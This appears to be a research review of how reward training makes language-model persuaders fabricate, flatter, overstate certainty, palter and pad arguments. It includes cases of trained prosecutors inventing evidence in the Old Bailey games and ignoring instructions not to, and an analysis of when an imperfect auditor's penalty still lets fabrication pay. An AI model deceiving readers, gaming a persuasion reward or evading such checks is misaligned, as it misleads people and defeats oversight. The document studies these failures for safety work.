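No published study seems to have trained a persuader on an improved simulated listener and then tested it on people. The Princeton persuaders interacted only with other models. Moore, Goodman and colleagues improved the listener but did not train a persuader on it, and left the question of transfer to future work. El and Zou tested a trained persuader on people, but the simulated audience they trained it on was an ordinary prompted model.

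Hackenburg's team came closest, testing replies chosen by their belief-change predictor in conversations with people. But best-of-n selection doesn't change the persuader's weights, which limits how far it could push the persuader's replies towards the predictor's errors.

A direct test would be to train one persuader on a plainly prompted simulated listener and another on an improved one, then try both persuaders on people at several stages of training. If the simulated gains kept growing while the human gains stalled, the persuader would be learning the listener's errors, and developers could use the stage at which the gains diverged to decide when to stop training.

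## Whether false claims persuade or only accompany persuasion

Researchers can use conversations with people to find out whether false claims persuade, a question that simulated listeners leave open. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds and checked the claims they had heard. The prompts and selection methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate too. False claims may themselves persuade people, or persuasive models may make more claims and get more of them wrong once they have used up the facts they can state reliably.

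If the false claims themselves are persuasive, developers must give up some persuasiveness to get honesty. But if arguments persuade because they contain many claims, some of which happen to be false, developers could remove the false ones and keep most of the effect.

Counting false claims cannot show whether they persuade or only accompany persuasion. Suppose one persuader makes 10 claims, 2 of them false, while another makes 20, 6 of them false, and every claim, true or false, moves the listener by 0.3 points. The second persuader moves the listener 3 points further and makes 4 more false claims, but its false claims are no more effective than its true ones. Showing that falsehood itself persuades requires evidence that a false claim works better than the true one the persuader could have made instead.

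### Accuracy and persuasion in political conversations

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In total, 42,357 British adults took part, many more than once, for 76,977 participations. The 19 models argued for 707 political positions, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasion effect is the difference in final agreement between people who had such a conversation and a control group who did not.

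GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100. The 81 percent of claims that scored above 50 were counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages, and their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this comparison gives little evidence of how well the scoring works on weaker models' claims.

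The table shows what several changes did to persuasion and to the share of claims rated accurate, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Ten times the training computation (open models) | +1.83 | +5.02 |
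| OpenAI's March 2025 GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first row is the closest to training on a persuasiveness reward, although best-of-n selection leaves the persuader's weights unchanged. Selection added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3, which is a large gain. Accuracy fell slightly, with about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. For commercial models, selection had no detectable effect in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third.

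Using a reward model built on GPT-4o to choose among an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's replies raised the Llama model's persuasion effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but this gain did not come from fine-tuning the small model itself.

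The middle rows of the table suggest that persuasion does not depend on falsehood. Among open models the team trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation training made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, probably because many of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o, which made fewer errors than the Llama models did. If the effects of imitation and selection on accuracy add up, a model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than the original.

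OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed the largest gain in persuasion and the largest loss of accuracy. But OpenAI did not publish what it changed, so the comparison cannot show whether one caused the other.

### More claims, more persuasion

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The most successful instruction was to use plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Its persuasion effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

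Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, although with so few instructions, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. The same pattern appeared when the team replaced the claim count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, so it doesn't depend on how a model counts claims.

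The team also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, instruction, selection method and personal information about the listener. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16 percent. Each conversation therefore had nearly seven false claims, up from about one, and nearly 16 accurate ones, up from about five. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, even if false claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones.

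This explanation must also account for why accuracy falls as the number of claims rises. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. That drop implies that only about 55 percent of the additional claims were accurate. The instruction was to use high-quality facts, so nobody was encouraging the model to lie. It probably used the facts it had learned most reliably first, then added ones it had learned less reliably.

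But density does not explain everything. The next table compares the fact-based instruction with all the others for the four commercial models in the third experiment. The fourth column shows the gain each model's extra claims would bring if each claim added 0.30 points.

| Model | Extra claims | Change in accurate share | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7.9 | −5 points | 2.4 | 1.9 |
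| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | −10 points | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 18.4 | −16 points | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | −28 points | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Grok-3, a model from xAI, added the most claims and lost the most accuracy, but its persuasiveness rose less than half as much as its extra claims would predict. Perhaps people gave less weight to its false claims, or perhaps nobody can take in that many claims in nine minutes. Data from four models, with fairly wide margins of error, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But if false claims were what persuaded people, the models that lost the most accuracy should have gained the most persuasiveness, and they didn't.

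The gains from the reward model are even harder to attribute to density. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that is about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must have been selecting replies mostly for some other quality, which the study does not identify. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that density explains 44 percent of the differences in persuasion among all their experimental conditions, so more than half could have other causes.

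The experiments also did not vary the number of claims by itself. An instruction to use facts may change a reply's length, tone and apparent expertise too. The 0.30-point figure therefore describes how claims and persuasion rose together, and adding a claim while changing nothing else might have a smaller effect.

### Telling a model to make things up

The second experiment tested this more directly. The team told the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary fact-based instruction. With the fabrication instruction, the share of accurate claims was 2.51 points lower. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower, but the confidence interval included zero, running from a loss of 1.74 points to a gain of 0.28. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion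 rather than its cause.

Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, this is better evidence about cause than any comparison of conversations that happened to contain falsehoods. But the instruction barely reduced accuracy. About 73 percent of claims were accurate when the model was told to fabricate, compared with about 75 percent otherwise, so the experiment tested only the effect of a small increase in false claims.

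A difference this small could mask a substantial advantage for false claims. If each conversation contained 15 claims, the instruction replaced about 0.4 true claims per conversation with false ones. If a true claim moves people by 0.3 points and a false one by 0.9, that would have raised persuasion by only about 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The result does rule out a large gain in persuasion from telling a model to lie in this way. We can infer much less from it about what would happen if a persuader invented most of its evidence, as the one in the surveillance-video trial began to do.

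The team's other test used all the experimental conditions. They fitted a line of this form to the average change in attitude in each condition:

change in attitude = a × (number of claims) + b × (number of inaccurate claims) + constant

Each additional accurate claim is then associated with a change of a, and each additional inaccurate claim with a change of a + b. If inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, b would be positive. The table gives the two sums in percentage points.

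| Data | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 13 models | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| First experiment, GPT-4o only | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 |

In every row, an extra inaccurate claim is associated with less persuasion than an extra accurate one, and the difference is statistically significant in the first and last rows. The first row probably exaggerates the difference because its 13 models include one with half a billion parameters whose claims were accurate only about 40 percent of the time, and a model that weak will argue badly in other ways too. The last row is more informative because it covers only leading commercial models. In that row, an extra accurate claim was associated with a third of a point more persuasion, and an extra inaccurate claim with almost no change.

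These comparisons are between whole conditions, which differ in more than their errors. For example, a model that gets its facts wrong may also choose less relevant ones. But if false claims themselves persuaded people, the conditions with more errors should be more persuasive, and none of the four datasets shows that pattern.

Accuracy scores also miss deception by omission. A persuader can mislead using only true claims by leaving out context that would change their meaning. Such a conversation would count as fully accurate here, so the results apply to false statements, not to misleading argument in general.

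### Arguing for a wrong answer

A persuader can usually find true things to say for either side of a political question. A false conclusion leaves fewer options. Someone who argues for a wrong answer to a trivia question has to lie, mislead or bluff.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this kind of persuasion with 1,242 people recruited online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Some quiz takers worked alone, while the rest chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer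 the persuader had argued for.

| Persuader | Quiz takers chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Quiz takers chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The gap between the columns doesn't prove that truth is far more persuasive, because many quiz takers already knew the answers and would have agreed with a truthful persuader anyway. If they would have scored 71 percent without a persuader, Claude's truthful arguments raised the share of right answers by about 18 points, and its deceptive arguments raised the share of wrong answers by about 17. If they would have scored higher than that on their own, the deceptive arguments moved people further.

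Claude's lead over the human persuaders was also larger when it deceived (10.3 points) than when it was truthful (3.5 points). But the human persuaders won 85 percent of the truthful cases, which left Claude little room to do better. Of the cases they lost, Claude won 23 percent of the truthful ones and 16 percent of the deceptive ones, so on this measure it was not especially good at deception.

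The quiz shows that false arguments can persuade people who have a financial reason to resist them. Claude's deceptive arguments significantly reduced quiz takers' accuracy compared with working alone. This is compatible with the political results, because a persuader arguing for a wrong quiz answer has no honest case to make. A persuader can need lies to support a false conclusion even if lies are no more persuasive than true claims when both are available.

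Claude's influence also faded over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu, Salvi and colleagues attribute the decline to quiz takers discovering that Claude was unreliable. A persuader trained on separate conversations, each with a new listener, never loses influence this way, so its reward overstates how much a lie helps anyone who deals with the same people again.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models assigned a false position made outright false statements in 51 percent of their conversations and merely misleading ones in 37 percent. Human persuaders were even more likely to make false statements. These figures do not show that the false statements caused the persuasion, since a persuader with a false position has few other options.

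Language models may be easier to fool than people. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) report that a single false argument from a trained persuader cut language models' accuracy to nearly zero, whereas people in the quiz rejected more than half of the wrong answers that Claude argued for. The persuaders differed as well as the listeners, so the contrast doesn't prove that people are more resistant, but it is a reason not to assume that an argument that fools a model will also fool a person.

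### Why the simulated trials point the other way

In the Old Bailey game, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt, but in the political conversations, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion. The two studies differ in at least four ways, each of which probably contributes to the difference in results.

The juror had instructions to believe the prosecutor's evidence. People arguing about immigration or rail fares know something about the subject and can doubt what they hear. They could also have looked up a claim, though few would do so in a nine-minute chat. The juror therefore gave an invented confession full weight, but people may have partly discounted an invented statistic.

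Wei and colleagues' correlations also don't establish the direction of causation. The same problem arises in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where early flattery predicted success even after controlling for how strongly the listener initially disagreed. The paper notes that flattery might persuade people, or might be a normal response to someone who is already being persuaded. Hackenburg's team avoided this problem in one comparison by randomly assigning the instruction to fabricate.

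The calculations also differ. The courtroom correlations compare speeches with and without fabrication but do not hold the number of claims fixed, and a speech with an invented witness usually contains more evidence in total. The same method would probably make false claims look persuasive in the political conversations too, since the most persuasive conversations contained about seven times as many false claims as the average one.

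The most interesting difference is the supply of true claims. A model arguing about a public policy can draw on everything it learned in training, so it can add a true claim almost as easily as a false one. The prosecutor had only the case file, and after using it up, had to invent any new evidence. An explanation based on information density therefore predicts the rise in fabrication during training without assuming that falsehood itself persuades, because the juror rewarded more evidence and the prosecutor had only false evidence left to add.

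If this is right, persuaders should fabricate more when the case file is short than when it is long. This could be tested easily with the Old Bailey records by sorting the trials by how many items of evidence each one contains. A shortage of real evidence would not excuse the training, because a confession invented to fill the gap is still false. But it would be a reason to give persuaders more true material, for example by letting them search for sources, as well as penalizing fabrication.

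## Whether training inflates length, confidence and rhetoric

An argument can get worse without adding false claims. Given a hedged argument for a payday loan ban, a persuader could double its length, remove the hedge, praise the reader's compassion, or replace a checkable point with a remark that many experts are worried. If the persuasiveness reward scores any of these changes slightly too highly, training will make that change more common.

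### How the true reward peaks and falls

*Over-optimisation* happens when the measured reward keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on general assistant prompts. Paying people to rate responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell.

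Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets the early rate of improvement and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n selection and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

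For best-of-n selection, the divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of candidates determines d. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Candidates | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The 12 to 20 candidates that Hackenburg's team used would fall well within the rising part of this curve. The best-of-n formula is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 candidates and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

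Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall. If the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of measured score brings this much true score on average:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

Because the fraction is always positive, this kind of noise makes gains smaller than expected but never turns them into losses. A loss must have another cause, such as a consistent bias toward a feature that doesn't help.

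Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

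√( min( log M, K ) )

Developers can therefore allow slightly more drift when they have more data. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent. The formula fitted the peaks well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although these tests selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a persuader.

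The benefit of the drift penalty is less clear. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Both could be right, since Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on their training settings.

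None of these curves comes from argument writing, and in all of them a model plays the part of the human judge.

### How a small bias grows

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such biases in 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, which is a score gap of only 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry formula. But with a drift penalty β of 0.1, the ideal persuader would multiply the odds of jargon by almost six, raising it from 20 percent of texts to 59 percent.

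Reward models can also exaggerate the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average, the added feature correlated positively with a reward model's preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training makes a feature more common. Let p be the share of texts that have it before training. In the notation used for the ideal persuader,

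change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) over texts with the feature, m₀ is the same average over texts without it, and Z is the average over all texts.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every hedged draft scores 1, while nine in ten confident drafts score 0 and the tenth scores 4, for an average of 0.4. If confident drafts start as half of all drafts, ideal training with β = 4 reduces their share to 48 percent. With β = 1, it raises their share to 70 percent, which a developer who compared only average scores would not expect.

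Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when a reward model reduces many human values to one number. Length is the most familiar example.

### Length

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two general assistants against a reward model on 13,000 prompts for writing, advice and instruction following. They then repeated the training with a length-control method. The token counts include the models' private reasoning.

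| Model and training | Average tokens | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 3,792 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen, reward only | 4,207 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen, length control | 2,845 | 50.5 | 20.4 | 26.0 |
| GLM, before | 6,571 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 53.0 |
| GLM, reward only | 7,199 | 80.6 | 60.2 | 40.1 |
| GLM, length control | 4,904 | 81.8 | 59.3 | 39.0 |

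Length rose by about 10 percent, which is modest compared with the gains in judged quality. Almost all of those gains remained when outputs were a quarter shorter than before training, so the extra length did not produce them. More worryingly, both models got worse at following precise instructions (last column), and length control did not help.

A simple length penalty or bonus can distort training, because adjusting one answer's score changes how training treats the others. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.69. The first is slightly above the mean, so training makes it more likely. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.08 to the fourth answer because it is short, the mean rises to 0.71 and training now makes the first answer less likely, though neither its quality nor its length has changed. Weng and colleagues avoid this by computing each answer's advantage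 from quality alone, then adding a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of that group. The bonus can therefore increase a good answer's advantage but cannot change whether any answer's advantage is positive or negative.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposed multiplying the reward by a length factor, after finding that subtracting a length penalty consistently lowered task reward. When Weng and colleagues tested this method at a similar level of compression, it kept 70 to 76 percent of the quality gain, while their own method kept 98 to 102 percent.

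In creative writing, the type of reward model made a larger difference. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a model trained on an ordinary scalar reward wrote responses 50 percent longer on average than a model that had learned from examples, and added more than three times as much needless explanation and self-praise. A model trained with a *generative* reward model, which writes out a judgment before scoring, produced responses only 3 percent longer than those of the example-trained model, with less than half as much explanation.

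Argument-writing experiments provide little evidence of how long arguments would become without a limit, because developers usually set one. Han and colleagues capped ToMAP's arguments at 200 tokens, with a penalty of 0.25 at 250 tokens and a maximum penalty of 0.5 at 300 or more, before weighting. Such a cap prevents padding but does not limit other features. In the 2024 work on direct preference methods, correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

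### Certainty

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the best evidence on certainty in argument writing. In the study, a small Gemma model argued 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, each from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged every pair in both orders. The reward came from its overall preferences about argument quality, minus a penalty for length.

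The judge agreed reasonably well with human ratings. On pairs from the argument dataset of Gretz and colleagues, it chose the argument that people had rated higher 78.5 percent of the time, excluding the third of pairs on which it had no consistent preference. Yet of all the features the researchers tracked, the reward most strongly favoured "must" and "should". Use of these words rose by 1.01 standard deviations between the first and second passes through the dilemmas, or 0.26 after adjusting for length. The arguments stated more duties but gave fewer reasons and concessions, as "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. "May" and "might" also became more common, so the arguments did not become uniformly dogmatic.

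The habit carried over to personal advice, where the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent by the model's own scoring, and by 10.6 percentage points by a larger judge's. The model also became more decisive on hard dilemmas, changing its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases when the two options swapped places, down from 14.3 percent. But it got slightly worse at picking the right moral for a fable, with accuracy falling from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

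The small judge's overall preferences most closely matched its judgments of rhetoric. For a model about seven times larger, the closest match was with its judgments of logic. A larger judge might therefore reward a different style, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train with one.

Other results on argument writing are mixed. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study increasingly told the juror how certain to be, whereas Cheng and You report that their trained persuaders wrote more informative and more calibrated arguments.

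A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, which teaches models to sound sure. This is plausible, but the essay does not measure the effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides direct evidence about rewards that ignore confidence, from small models trained on mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident, while those trained with variants of the *Brier score* were mostly well calibrated.

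The Brier score charges a model (c − outcome)², where c is its stated confidence and the outcome is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected charge is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when c equals p, so a model does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. This depends on squaring the difference. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the plain distance |c − outcome| instead, which would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.42 when it reports 70 percent but only 0.30 when it claims certainty.

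Either method works only where someone knows the right answer, so it could cover the checkable claims in an argument about payday loans but not its conclusion.

### Agreement with the reader

*Sycophancy* means flattering readers or endorsing their mistakes. To test whether reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

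As the scores predicted, considering more candidates in best-of-n selection made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting version, even though the reward favoured correction on most questions. Perhaps the starting model already gave corrections on many of those questions, leaving little room for improvement.

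The formula for the change in share also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing response:

penalty = β × log( m₁ / m₀ )

This makes the two averages equal, so agreement stays as common as it was before training. In the confident-drafts example, with β = 1, the penalty would be 0.85. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a persuader could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

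Those results concern general assistants. So does Lambert's example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which told a user who felt like "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". An argument-writing model usually has an assigned side, so it cannot simply endorse the reader's conclusion, but it can still accept the reader's premises. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model on argument quality, it accepted the questionable framing of advice posts more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2). It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before.

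In comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while commercial language models prompted to act as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a prompted model may therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that the raters did not have.

### Vague and selectively true statements

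In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for truth. They counted four kinds of bullshit in a shopping assistant's replies before and after training on user satisfaction. It is unclear whether the increases they reported are relative or in percentage points. They also estimated how much each kind changed the shopper's utility, holding the other three fixed.

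| Kind | Meaning | Increase | Effect on utility before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording without substance | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Assertions without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

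Paltering, which means misleading people with true but selective statements, increased the most with training and became the most harmful. For example, an investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. A penalty for false claims wouldn't prevent this, because the statement about returns is true. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how much shoppers gained.

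A language model did the labelling, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, so the label counts are rough. The same training also raised all four kinds on political questions, which are closer to argument writing, but only by about 4 to 10 percent.

Weasel words and unsupported assertions both became more common in this experiment, while the moral arguments became more direct. The effect of training on style varies between models, even within persuasion research. The election speeches in El and Zou's study became more populist, while the ToMAP persuader used fewer rhetorical devices than its untrained version.

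### When readers disagree with the quality score

In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) gave posts from ChangeMyView and relevant evidence to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked it for counter-arguments in three styles. An automatic scorer from IBM's Project Debater rated their quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain style scored 0.74, the style that stressed facts and references scored 0.81, and the style that put questions to the reader scored 0.75. An older system scored 0.54.

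Readers still preferred arguments written by people. In about 10,000 rankings by 1,879 respondents, human arguments had an average rank (lower is better) of 2.19 in the factual style and 2.24 in the questioning style, compared with 2.56 and 2.93 for GPT-3.5's. The human arguments made fewer claims, were more specific and were less polite.

Verma and colleagues conclude that readers preferred the questioning style to the factual one, but their published averages show the opposite. By those averages, readers rated the factual style higher of the two machine styles, as the scorer did. The published scores cover only machine-written arguments, so they don't show that the scorer would have ranked the human-written ones lower. Hengle and colleagues' result is a clearer case of disagreement, because specialists preferred the system with the lower score.

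Nobody trained GPT-3.5 on the Project Debater score. Training a persuader on that score would have rewarded the factual style, which Verma and colleagues suspect led to essays with no personal engagement.

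## Whether a better reward repairs the arguments, and at what cost

A developer whose persuader has started inventing confessions can tell it what is forbidden, start from a better-behaved model, penalise misconduct in the reward, or train the persuader to recognise its own inventions. Wei and colleagues tried each of these on their Old Bailey prosecutors, using the stubborn juror, and measured belief shift and the number of misaligned strategies per game.

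### Instructions and clean examples

The new instructions defined every strategy on the researchers' list and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Some persuaders also trained on clean examples. To make these, Wei and colleagues set aside 200 of the 1,121 training trials, had a teacher model prosecute them, and discarded every game in which the auditor found a forbidden strategy. The persuader then learned to imitate the remaining 614 games. The teacher was either the persuader's own untrained model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

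The table shows how much each change reduced misaligned strategies per game before reinforcement learning began.

| Change | 4-billion-parameter persuader | 8-billion-parameter persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and its own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |

Most of this wore off during 100 steps of reinforcement learning on belief shift, although the persuaders that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed cleaner than the others. The formula for the ideal persuader suggests why. A cleaner starting model lowers the initial odds of fabrication, but the reward still multiplies those odds by the same factor. In the payday loan example with β = 0.25, lowering the initial share of made-up statistics from 10 to 5 percent lowers the final share only from 86 to 74 percent.

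The persuaders could restate their instructions and still break them. In one case, Samuel Harvey, a horse-dealer, was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. In its private reasoning, the persuader listed the permitted strategies it would use and wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then presented a letter that it dated 1 November and described as verified against estate records. Neither detail was in the file. It also placed the letter a week before the assault, though 1 November was only two days before.

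Instructions to be truthful were also unreliable in Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling game. Compared with the ordinary prompt, a prompt to be truthful lowered the deception score of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Charging for misconduct

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward itself:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − λ × number of misaligned strategies

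The auditor decides whether each of the 11 strategies appears anywhere in the game, and each one that does lowers the reward by λ, set at 0.3. Training ran for 200 steps, with the instructions kept in the prompt.

Suppose an invented witness would add 0.2 to the belief shift. With λ at 0.1, the invention still earns a net 0.1, so training encourages it. With λ at 0.3, it loses 0.1. But if the auditor misses half of all fabrications, the average charge falls to 0.15 and the invention earns 0.05 again. Ignoring false alarms, one fabrication pays whenever

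gain in belief shift > λ × chance of detection

If the auditor catches half of the dishonest games, λ must therefore exceed 0.4. False alarms raise this threshold because they penalize honest speeches too. If the auditor also flags one honest game in ten, λ must exceed 0.5.

Another gap in this penalty is that it counts each strategy only once per game, so fabrications after the first don't increase it. The table shows the net effect on the reward if each fabrication adds 0.2 and the auditor's misses are independent.

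| Inventions in one game | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.3, auditor misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Two | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

Even with a perfect auditor and the higher penalty, a persuader can gain more reward than it loses by inventing two witnesses. Wei and colleagues' auditor already lists each fabricated claim, so a developer could penalize every one.

The penalty worked fairly well in practice. The next table shows how misaligned strategies per game changed and how much belief shift improved after training with it.

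| Persuader | Starting point | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | Instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Imitating clean games from GPT-5.4-mini now had a lasting benefit, probably because the penalty kept training from undoing it. Persuaders that had imitated their own clean games ended up about the same as those given only the instructions. Wei and colleagues report that the best combination gave the small persuaders a balance of persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter persuader, with a DeepSeek model as the juror, and in the house-selling and nutrition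 games.

The loss of persuasion looks large. Training on belief shift alone raised the shift by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one, so the penalised persuaders kept roughly a fifth to two fifths of that gain. But the unpenalised persuaders brought the juror close to certainty across the 100 test trials partly with invented evidence, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The loss matters only where the real evidence is strong, and the published averages do not separate those cases from the weak ones.

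Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones, probably because coercion is mostly wording. A prosecutor can stop saying that guilt is 98 percent likely without giving up any evidence, but dropping an invented witness removes part of the case. The published results for penalised persuaders count strategies, so they do not show how far the number of fabricated claims fell.

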